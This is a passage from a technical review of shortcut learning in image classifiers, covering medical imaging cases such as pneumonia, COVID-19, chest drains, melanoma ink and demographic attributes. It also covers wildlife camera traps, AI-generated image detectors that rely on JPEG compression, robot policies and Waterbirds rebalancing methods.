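The models did better at the training hospitals when the hospital was more predictive of the label, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. Like the experiment in which Stojnić and colleagues tied 22 compression settings to ImageNet classes, this one varies predictivity and leaves the images' other properties much the same. The result is therefore good evidence that the models learned to use the hospital because it correlated with the label.

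The evidence that this also damaged their ability to recognise pneumonia is weaker. The Indiana results get worse as the imbalance grows, but their confidence intervals overlap, and the significance tests compare Indiana with the training hospitals, not one Indiana result with another. The model trained on all the images did best at Indiana despite a 28-fold difference in pneumonia rates, perhaps because it had far more training images.

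Availability is harder to assess than predictivity. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The hospital's traces are therefore easy to detect and cover much of the image. But the researchers did not make the traces harder to detect while keeping the pneumonia rates fixed, so we can't tell from the data how much availability added to the models' reliance on them. An optimal classifier for the pooled images would also use the hospital, and they did not calculate how much.

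The evidence about the metal token comes from heat maps of this second network, which used the token to help identify the hospital. The study reports no test of whether masking the token changed the pneumonia predictions, so accounts claiming that the pneumonia model used the token go beyond the evidence.

The hospital predicted the pneumonia label partly because the labelling method differed between hospitals. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

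A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

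Later work treats such signatures as a general problem. *ShortKit-ML*, an April 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts in medical embeddings, cites earlier findings that the scanner model can strongly predict hip-fracture labels and that pathology classifiers can rely on where a slide came from. A slide's colours depend on both the tissue and the laboratory that stained it, so a network could learn to associate a laboratory's colours with the cancers most common among its slides. Showing that a particular classifier does this would require data in which the laboratory doesn't predict the diagnosis, similar to Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort.

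### COVID-19 models that read image markings

The pneumonia models were trained on X-rays from hospitals with different rates of disease. Many early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of this problem, because their developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this kind of research model. Their positives were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the 112,120 images in the NIH collection.

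Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly, whether it is an arrow, the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, or the position of the shoulders. Under the strict definition, such a difference is not a shortcut feature, because no sign of disease in the lungs could predict the label better. An optimal classifier for the training data would have relied on the source of the images, so availability is not needed to explain the failure, although the markings may also have been easier to learn.

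The models lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from Valencia. Models trained on the Valencia images also did well on new images from their own collections and badly on images from the others, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different periods.

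The researchers checked two other possible causes of the fall in accuracy. The first was network size, but simpler models had the same problem, so it did not explain the fall. The second was a difference in what the label meant. Publications tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while some patients in Valencia had a positive laboratory test but may have had normal lungs. A gap remained even when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

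To test the markings directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the new marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. In the positive one, it divided them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps nearly always had a smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that a marker can have an enormous effect on the output, but they don't measure how many diagnoses would change across a collection.

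Comparing accuracy across hospitals can miss a shortcut that works at all of them. In the same study, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the training hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both, a model can rely on it without losing accuracy. COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients were positioned differently in both sets of collections, so part of the accuracy that remained in Valencia may also have come from a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. That follows only if shortcuts explain all of the measured drop in performance and some of the performance that remained, and they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

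The researchers interviewed in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* said that changing the architecture had made little difference, while better data had helped a lot. They advised every participating hospital to supply both positive and negative images. In the pneumonia study's balanced cohort, where each hospital had the same share of sick patients, the AUC was nearly the same at the training hospitals and in Indiana.

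Validation at new hospitals still misses some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits usually divide test images by recorded categories such as age or sex. A model may instead fail on images with a signal property that clinical records don't mention. Software that flags unusual images can also miss small differences in how a scanner acquired them. Clustering images by a network's embeddings may not help either, because training encourages the network to discard such differences.

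### Pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains

Some shortcuts come from medical treatment and are much the same in every hospital. A chest drain, for example, is usually easier to see in an X-ray than the collapsed lung (pneumothorax) it treats. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a research model trained on the NIH images.

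A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. This method, *error auditing*, can find a shortcut that nobody suspected, but it requires someone who can recognise the pattern. The radiologist then labelled the drains in all the test images with pneumothorax and found them in 80%. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

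If all the comparisons used the same healthy patients, the AUCs for these two groups would give an overall AUC of 0.91, but the study reports 0.87. It also reports that a positive prediction was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Much of that difference would arise even if the model detected both groups equally well, because the group with drains had four times as many patients and so would produce more correct positives for the same number of false alarms. In that case, the lower figure would still have been only about 69%.

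Murali and colleagues' network had a similar gap, and in both studies the cause might only be that untreated collapses are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides evidence against that explanation, because it found that a model gave images with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax even among patients without pneumothorax. The evidence for these patients must come mainly from CheXpert, another public collection, because the NIH images without pneumothorax had no drain labels. Patients with drains may still differ from others in ways the comparison didn't control for. Erasing the drain from an image and leaving the lung untouched would be a more direct test.

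The missing drain labels also make it impossible to calculate the drain's predictivity. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and 40 of them (80%) have a drain. If 1% of the other patients have drains, about four in five patients with drains have a pneumothorax. If 10% do, fewer than a third have one. All of these figures except the 80% are invented, and the published results don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

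The early layers of Murali and colleagues' network seemed to respond to chest drains, which is some evidence that drains are highly available. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe drains as clearly visible, but this is a radiologist's judgement, not a measurement of what the network can extract. Neither group varied the visibility of the drains while keeping their frequency constant. As with the hospital signatures, availability plausibly contributes to the shortcut, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other factors.

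The labels may have increased networks' reliance on chest drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some images in the NIH collection have positive labels although they were taken after treatment. If the lung has re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible feature that agrees with the label, and a network that ignored it would be marked wrong.

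Because drains are a standard treatment, a model that relies on them could easily pass a cross-hospital comparison. Zech and colleagues warned that it might still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain. This shift is between stages of treatment, so it can happen within a single hospital.

However, poor performance on a subgroup does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the cervical part of the bone. Subtle fractures are hard to see, and cervical ones made up only 13% of the fractures in the test set. Either fact could explain the lower detection rates even if the model used no non-core features. The researchers use the term *hidden stratification* for any case in which a model's average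 performance conceals poor performance on a subgroup.

The same problem affects newer systems that combine images and language. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that models with good average accuracy can fail badly on particular findings. The paper repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax, so errors in automatically extracted labels can't explain the result. However, a model can fail on a finding without relying on a shortcut, simply because it never learned to recognise the finding.

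### A melanoma classifier misled by ink and scale bars

One neural network approved for sale estimates the probability of melanoma from a magnified photograph of the skin. Surgeons sometimes mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected the network's diagnosis. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, so differences between patients could not explain a change in the output. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

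| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly labeled harmless (its *specificity*) fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC fell much less because ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so their order within the marked set stayed mostly the same. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, marked moles would be ranked against unmarked melanomas, and the AUC would probably fall more.

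The cropped photographs are an imperfect control. The classifier did better on them than on the original unmarked ones, so cropping must have helped in some way other than removing the ink. It may have removed hairs or other distractions, or made the lesion larger in the image. Comparing the first two rows avoids this problem.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, repeated the test with the scale bars that some cameras print on their images. They used the same 130 lesions and a market-approved classifier called Moleanalyzer-pro. It was probably a later version of the earlier classifier, since its training set had grown from over 120,000 images to over 150,000. This time they added the bars digitally, so the rest of each photograph stayed identical.

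Specificity was 87.9% without a bar. Two of the six bar designs did not reduce it significantly, but the other four lowered it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier flagged every harmless mole as a melanoma. The number of melanomas it detected did not change significantly with any design.

These paired tests give much stronger evidence of reliance than a cross-hospital comparison, but they don't show why the network came to rely on these features. The 2019 study suggests that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of moles, which would make it predictive, but gives no counts. Without them, one can't calculate how much weight an optimal classifier would give to ink. The scale bars raise the same problem. The harmful designs may have appeared more often with melanomas in the training data, or the network may have found them easier to detect. The bars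 may also have been unfamiliar and disturbed the output without having predicted anything in training.

Both studies tested an authorised product under experimental conditions and did not record its mistakes in routine care. They don't report how many photographs in practice contain ink or a harmful scale bar, so their results can't be used to estimate the number of unnecessary biopsies. Clinics can avoid the problem by leaving the markings out of photographs, as both studies recommend.

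More recent criticism of marketed software concerns its accuracy in new patient populations. *The Case for Local AI Development*, from February 2026, discusses the limits of international programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays when they are used for former miners in southern Africa, and names shortcut learning as one reason accuracy falls in a new population. But many of these miners have silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust that can look like tuberculosis, so a program that examined only the lungs might also fail. Identifying a shortcut in such a product would require a paired test like the one for the melanoma classifier.

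### Race, age and sex

Networks can also recognise characteristics of the patient. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) cites a finding by Gichoya and colleagues that a network could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with exceptional accuracy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a chest X-ray model on five public datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than those of radiologists reading the same kinds of image. It also encoded more information about race than the radiologists could detect.

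It is tempting to conclude that the model missed disease because it recognised race. But *encoding* an attribute means only that someone can recover it from the network's internal responses. *Using* it means that it affects the diagnosis. In a simplified network with two internal values, let h₁ measure the shadows in the lungs and h₂ the patient's race, with a diagnostic score of

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

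A second classifier can predict race from h₂ whatever the weights are, but if w₂ is 0, race has no influence on the score. Real networks mix many attributes in each value, so the separation is rarely this clean. Even so, being able to predict race from a network's values doesn't show that the score depends on race. For the same reason, Stojnić and colleagues measured separately whether information about cameras and compression was present and whether it affected the model's output.

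People who worry about models encoding demographic attributes can reply that a network can't use an attribute it doesn't encode, and that diagnostic training encourages the use of any attribute that reduces errors. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made demographic attributes harder to detect and the model fairer. This is what we would expect if the model had been using those attributes, but the alterations could also have improved fairness by making the model less sensitive to differences in image quality between groups.

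Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a more direct test. They train a network on two tasks at once, the diagnosis and an attribute such as age, with shared layers that feed both outputs. The training step for the shared layers is proportional to

g_diagnosis + λ · g_attribute

where each g is the change that would improve one task. A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative λ makes them encode it more weakly. By training many networks with different values of λ, one can see whether the gap in accuracy between age groups changes as the encoding changes.

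Suppose the networks miss more disease in younger patients than in older ones. If the gap grows from, say, 3 to 12 percentage points as age becomes easier to recover, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays about the same, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as milder disease in the younger group. This comparison works only if the networks diagnose the disease about equally well, because a change in overall accuracy can alter the gap by itself.

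Brown and colleagues applied the test to tasks in radiology and dermatology and found cases where a model was unfair for reasons other than shortcut learning. A gap between demographic groups therefore does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. They also point out that an attribute may be causally linked to the disease. If older patients are more likely to have a condition, some reliance on age improves the diagnosis, and one has to decide how much is acceptable.

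A demographic gap can appear even when the model treats the groups the same. If women in a test set have more hard-to-see findings than men, the model will miss more disease in women. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* controls for this by giving every demographic group the same mixture of findings and labels.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model's fairness changes when the model is used at another site. The study covered radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including chest X-rays from six datasets, and tested models on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. As the title indicates, fairness carries over only to a limited extent.

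An invented example shows one way this can happen. At the first hospital, a model misses 20% of sick women and 10% of sick men because the women there tend to have milder disease. The developers lower the threshold for women until the model misses 10% of each group. At a second hospital, where men and women have equally severe disease, the lower threshold makes the model miss more men than women and raise more false alarms about women. The correction depended on the first hospital's mix of patients, much as the pneumonia model's advantage depended on its two hospitals.

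### How common are these failures?

These cases don't show how often medical imaging classifiers rely on shortcuts. To estimate that, researchers would have to test a representative sample of classifiers and publish every result. But they often choose a model because they suspect a problem, and a dramatic failure is easier to publish than an audit that finds no problem.

The effect on the literature can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 classifiers rely seriously on a shortcut and that auditors test all of them without error. If half of the audits that find a shortcut appear in print, but only a tenth of those that find nothing, readers will see 50 failures and 90 successes. The published failure rate is 36% and the true one is 10%. (Nobody knows the real publication rates.)

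Other omissions make the problem look smaller than it is. Comparing hospitals will not reveal a shortcut that works in all of them, such as the chest drain. Outside researchers can test a commercial product only if they have access to it, and a manufacturer that discovers a shortcut may correct it without telling anyone. No one knows how far these gaps offset the first bias, so the published cases can't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than it appears.

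The cases are also less independent than they look, because all three X-ray studies used the same NIH collection of 112,120 images. They share its patients, its automatically extracted labels and any errors in those labels. Physics World mentions that researchers built thousands of COVID-19 models in a year and that DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds. The audited models were variations on one representative design, which the auditors trained themselves because the original developers had published instructions instead of trained models. The audit is therefore good evidence about a popular way of building such models, but much weaker evidence about what proportion of the thousands failed.

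Registering audits before running them would help others see when results were never published. The two studies of the melanoma classifier were in the German Clinical Trials Register, whereas Zech and colleagues state that they had no analysis plan in advance. Even with registration, auditors would still choose which products to test. A usable failure rate would require drawing authorised products at random, including products that nobody suspects, and giving each the same paired tests.

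## Wildlife cameras, image forensics and robots

Outside medicine, the standard example of a shortcut is a horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two research models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The two models ranked horse pictures above other pictures about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

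Heat maps suggested that the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. The photographs came from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for years.

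Only a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so it can't explain most of the model's score. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps by similarity, they found that the model also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at riding shows. Their prediction that the model would probably fail to detect horses in real-world images therefore depends on these cues as well as the tag.

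The Fisher vector model calculated separate statistics for different areas of the image, which probably made a tag in a fixed corner easy to use. The deep network had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, which includes horse classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The deep network also used a shortcut, the plain blue padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) also describes a deep model that learned to use the horse tag.

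### Why a fixed camera makes the background useful

A camera trap is an outdoor camera triggered by heat or movement. It photographs the same scene for months, and each site has its own mix of species. Suppose that 80% of the animals at one camera are coyotes and 20% are bobcats, with the proportions reversed at another. A classifier could be right 80% of the time by recognising the scene and naming the more common animal there. At a third camera the scene would not help, and it could mislead the classifier if it resembled one of the first two.

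The background is probably also highly available, because it fills most of the frame and changes little between pictures, while the animal may be small, blurred or half hidden by a bush. As with Waterbirds, a random test set would share these backgrounds with the training data, so it would not reveal the problem.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained research models on images from ten cameras, then tested them on images taken by the same cameras on other days and on images from nine new cameras. The table gives the error rates for images that contain animals.

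| Input | Training cameras | New cameras | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 2.4 |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the difference in error between the two sets of cameras, but the ratio of their errors didn't fall. The background is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, unless the little that remains around the animal matters a great deal. New cameras also photograph animals from different heights and distances, and some use infrared light while others use a white flash.

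Beery and colleagues thought a different mix of species was unlikely to explain the gap, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets. Training on more pictures from the same cameras made little difference. Using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped images at new cameras from 80.6% to only 83.4%.

### Cropping the image and removing the background

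Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, came closer to a controlled test. They trained three research models on the same collection, using whole images, images cropped to the animal, and crops from which a segmentation program had also removed the background. Each table cell gives accuracy at the training cameras, followed by accuracy at a new one.

| Network | Whole image | Crop | Crop without background |
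|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4% / 54.4% | 89.6% / 75.2% | 87.3% / 70.8% |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9% / 53.0% | 90.1% / 75.0% | 89.2% / 75.5% |
| EfficientViT | 83.5% / 60.4% | 87.2% / 76.9% | 85.5% / 74.2% |

Cropping raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points at the training cameras and by 17 to 22 points at the new one. It also enlarges the animal, because the networks shrink every picture to the same size. A clearer view of the animal might help more at a new site, where the networks can't use a familiar scene. Even then, the larger gain at the new camera would be evidence that the networks used the scene at the training cameras.

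Removing the rest of the background didn't consistently narrow the gap. Either the remaining strip of background didn't matter, or damage to the animal's outline offset any benefit from removing it. Vyskočil and Picek note that the segmentation program begins to fail on infrared pictures and small animals. Their figures for a new location come from a single camera, so an unusual site could strongly affect the results for all three networks.

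### Tools that conservation groups use

Current tools usually find the animal first and then classify the cropped image. SpeciesNet is a classifier that identifies nearly 2,500 categories of animal. Conservation groups have used it through the Wildlife Insights platform since 2019, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports a test on camera-trap projects held out from training. The model named a species 83% of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases, so it gave the correct species about 78% of the time.

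According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), SpeciesNet also filters its answers by the country where the picture was taken. Location is useful evidence about species. The filter lets the user supply the location and correct it if it is wrong, which isn't possible when a network infers the location from the scenery.

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested SpeciesNet and DeepFaune, a European classifier that conservation groups also use, on 20,212 British images from a citizen-science project. He compared them with DeepFaune-UK, a version of DeepFaune he fine-tuned for British species and released for others to use. DeepFaune-UK named the exact animal, or correctly reported an empty picture, 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet.

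Almost 35 points of DeepFaune's apparent error came from its list of labels, not from a failure to generalise to new sites. For example, it has only one label for squirrels, so it can't distinguish red squirrels from grey ones. When Fergus accepted answers at DeepFaune's level of detail, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, slightly above DeepFaune-UK's. On pictures from 26 contributors whose images didn't overlap with his training data, DeepFaune and two versions of DeepFaune-UK all scored about 90% by this standard.

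Results vary much more between individual cameras. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated deployment by testing BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images and text, on archived pictures of animals, cropped from the images of 546 cameras. The model received the list of species found at each site. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

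Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on earlier pictures from a camera and tested it on later ones. Average accuracy over 20 cameras fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, although each camera stayed in the same place. Many species had few or no training pictures in a given period, and both the species and the vegetation changed over time. A training method that gave more weight to rare species and adjusted fewer of the network's parameters raised the average to 82.2%. The shortage of examples was therefore probably a large part of the problem, though adjusting fewer parameters may also have stopped the model from learning the local background.

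Other studies also report problems with rare species. In *Can CNN‐based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (2022), excluding the rarest species raised overall accuracy from 72.8% to 76.3%. Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* describes a study that found current tools good enough to use with standard ecological models for many common species, but not for very rare or easily confused ones. A network can fail on a rare species because it was trained on too few examples, whatever the background.

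### Detectors that respond to compression and size

Compression is better suited to controlled tests than scenery, because researchers can change it without changing what a picture shows. Stojnić and colleagues showed in their encoder experiments that networks can learn to use compression. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that research models that classify pictures as photographs or AI-generated images use it too.

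GenImage, a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and the generated pictures are PNG files, which don't. Several other datasets for this task have the same difference. A detector can therefore use traces of JPEG compression to separate the two classes. As with the early COVID-19 models, the correlation between file format and class is enough on its own to explain the failure.

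When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated pictures, detectors labelled many more of them as photographs. That result alone is ambiguous, because compression can also destroy the traces that a generator leaves. So the researchers tested a detector trained on pictures from Midjourney, one of the generators, on genuine photographs that had never been compressed. It labelled 80.5% of them as photographs, rising to 94.8% after light compression (JPEG quality 95) and 100% after heavy compression (quality 60). These photographs had no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of a photograph.

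The detectors also used the original image size. A ResNet-50 receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, but larger pictures need more shrinking, which leaves different traces. The detectors did worse on photographs whose original size was close to that of the generated pictures in their training data.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained detectors on photographs and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. The table gives average accuracy across the eight generators.

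| Detector | Original training data | Matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy improved even though matching reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The researchers also balanced the subjects of the pictures and compressed the PNG test images for the retrained detectors, so the gain of 11 or 12 points may not come entirely from removing the two shortcuts. Accuracy on one generator, Wukong, fell by about 7 points. Its pictures are the same size as those used in training, so the original detectors had probably benefited from the size difference there.

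Poor image quality remained a problem after the compression shortcut was removed. A ResNet-50 trained with matched compression averaged 67.2% on lightly compressed test images but 55.1% on heavily compressed ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Heavy compression may remove the evidence a detector needs, or it may be unfamiliar to a network trained at one quality setting.

Social media platforms often compress and resize uploaded pictures, so a detector with the compression shortcut would tend to mistake a generated picture for a photograph once someone had posted it. But these experiments used research detectors and generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their error rates are a poor guide to how detectors now in use perform. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs, which makes dependence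 on compression easier to spot.

### Robots and irrelevant objects

A robot *policy* is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Developers can start from a *robotic foundation model*, pretrained on many tasks, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task they need. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* examines whether such policies depend on irrelevant parts of the scene. The policies were research models, tested in simulation and on one type of robot arm.

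The researchers first trained a small network to mark the robot and the objects that matter for a task, using masks that people had drawn with the help of software. During fine-tuning, they compared each mask with the policy's *attention*, the weight it gave to each part of the image. The policy learned by reducing

L = L_action + λ · L_attention

where L_action measures the error in its movements, L_attention measures the mismatch between the attention and the mask, and λ sets the importance of the mismatch. The two goals often conflicted. In 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, the researchers removed the part of the attention update that would have worked against learning the movements. The finished policy receives the whole image and doesn't need the masks.

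In simulation, they gave four models 500 demonstrations of each of eight tasks. They tested the policies in scenes like those in training and in scenes with three to five unrelated objects on the tabletop. On the real arm, they fine-tuned one model (π0.5) with 300 demonstrations of each of five tasks, including assembling a lamp and folding cloth. The changed scenes for these tasks included spare furniture parts, socks and an open cabinet door. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks.

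| Model | Usual scene | Changed scene | Usual scene, with masks | Changed scene, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, simulated | 78% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 61% | 27% | 65% | 50% |
| π0.5, simulated | 83% | 41% | 88% | 71% |
| Motus, simulated | 86% | 53% | 89% | 79% |
| π0.5, real arm | 60% | 27% | 69% | 53% |

The real-arm figures come from 150 attempts in each condition. In the changed scenes, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 40 attempts and fine-tuning with masks in 80. Physical causes, such as an object blocking the arm, may account for some of the failures but are unlikely to explain this difference, because both policies faced the same kinds of obstacle.

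Attention maps provide additional evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap between π0.5's attention and human-drawn masks was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the usual scenes. With masks in training, it was 0.93. The increase is unsurprising because the training rewarded this overlap. Attention to a region also doesn't prove that the region affects the robot's movement. The success rates are better evidence because the training didn't directly reward success in changed scenes.

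It is less certain whether the policies had learned shortcuts in the strict sense. The extra objects weren't in the demonstrations, so the policies couldn't have learned that they predicted a movement. The policies may have relied on the look of an uncluttered table, or the unfamiliar objects may just have disturbed their output. To separate these explanations, researchers could place a red cloth on the table whenever the demonstration moves left and a blue one whenever it moves right, then swap the cloths. If the arm followed the cloth instead of the object it was meant to pick up, the cloth would be a shortcut.

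### What a new site changes at once

In all these cases, data collection tied a detail to the correct answer or kept it nearly constant. Most of the tagged pictures in the photo benchmark showed horses, each wildlife camera kept the same view, each class of picture had its own file format, and the robot demonstrations used similar scenes. The clearest evidence that models relied on such details comes from the tag and the JPEG files, where researchers could change one detail and leave the rest of the picture almost untouched.

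A new camera site changes the background, viewing angle, lighting and mix of species all at once. Beery and colleagues measured a 22-point rise in errors that combines the effects of all these changes, and easier pictures at the new sites could have hidden part of the background's effect. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* recommends testing a model where people will use it. A conservation group can use such a test to decide whether to trust a tool, but not to find out why the tool fails.

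To isolate the effect of the background, researchers could cut animals out of pictures from familiar and new cameras and paste each animal, at the same size, onto backgrounds from both kinds of camera. A fair test would compare two pasted versions, as Xiao and colleagues did on ImageNet, so some animals would have to be pasted onto another picture from their own camera.

That experiment could show that the classifier used the scene, but not that it used the scene too much. Researchers could measure how predictive the scene was in training by counting each species at each camera. To test for availability, they could blur the training backgrounds while keeping those counts fixed, as long as a network could still tell the sites apart.

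## Experiments that change what a classifier relies on

Pasting animals onto backgrounds from other cameras would show which features a trained classifier uses. Changing the training data, the images or the network can also help explain why it relies on those features. But many popular remedies change several things at once, so one can work without showing whether predictivity or availability caused the shortcut.

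### Accuracy in each group

Most of these experiments report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. The table gives all four group accuracies for the pretrained ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues tested on Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of training images | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.4% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 76.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 47.2% |
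| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 92.7% |

The worst-group accuracy is 47.2%. The average accuracy is 96.4% when groups are weighted by their share of the training images, but 83.8% on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Papers differ in which average they report, so their figures are often not comparable.

The worst-performing group here is also the smallest and belongs to the rarer class. If its accuracy rises, the network may be relying less on the background, recognising waterbirds better, or predicting "waterbird" more often.

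### Making the background less predictive

The cleanest way to change predictivity is to change how the training set is built. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. When they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each version, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. The backgrounds looked the same in all three versions, so predictivity probably caused the differences in accuracy.

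Developers who can't collect more images of waterbirds on land can rebalance the images they have. One method, *subsampling*, discards images until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% in a 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues. A pretrained network evidently needs few images to learn to recognize waterbirds once the background no longer predicts the label.

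*Upweighting* keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often, so the network sees each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with *group-robust training*, which minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one image, and the sum is over the n_g training images in group g. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2% in the average loss that ordinary training minimizes, but they determine the whole objective in group-robust training while their loss is the highest of any group.

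The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an image, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size and ℓ is the loss on the image, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then scales the training step by the group's weight, so groups that the network handles badly gain influence over training.

To do this, the algorithm needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to label the backgrounds as well as the birds. The finished network doesn't need these labels.

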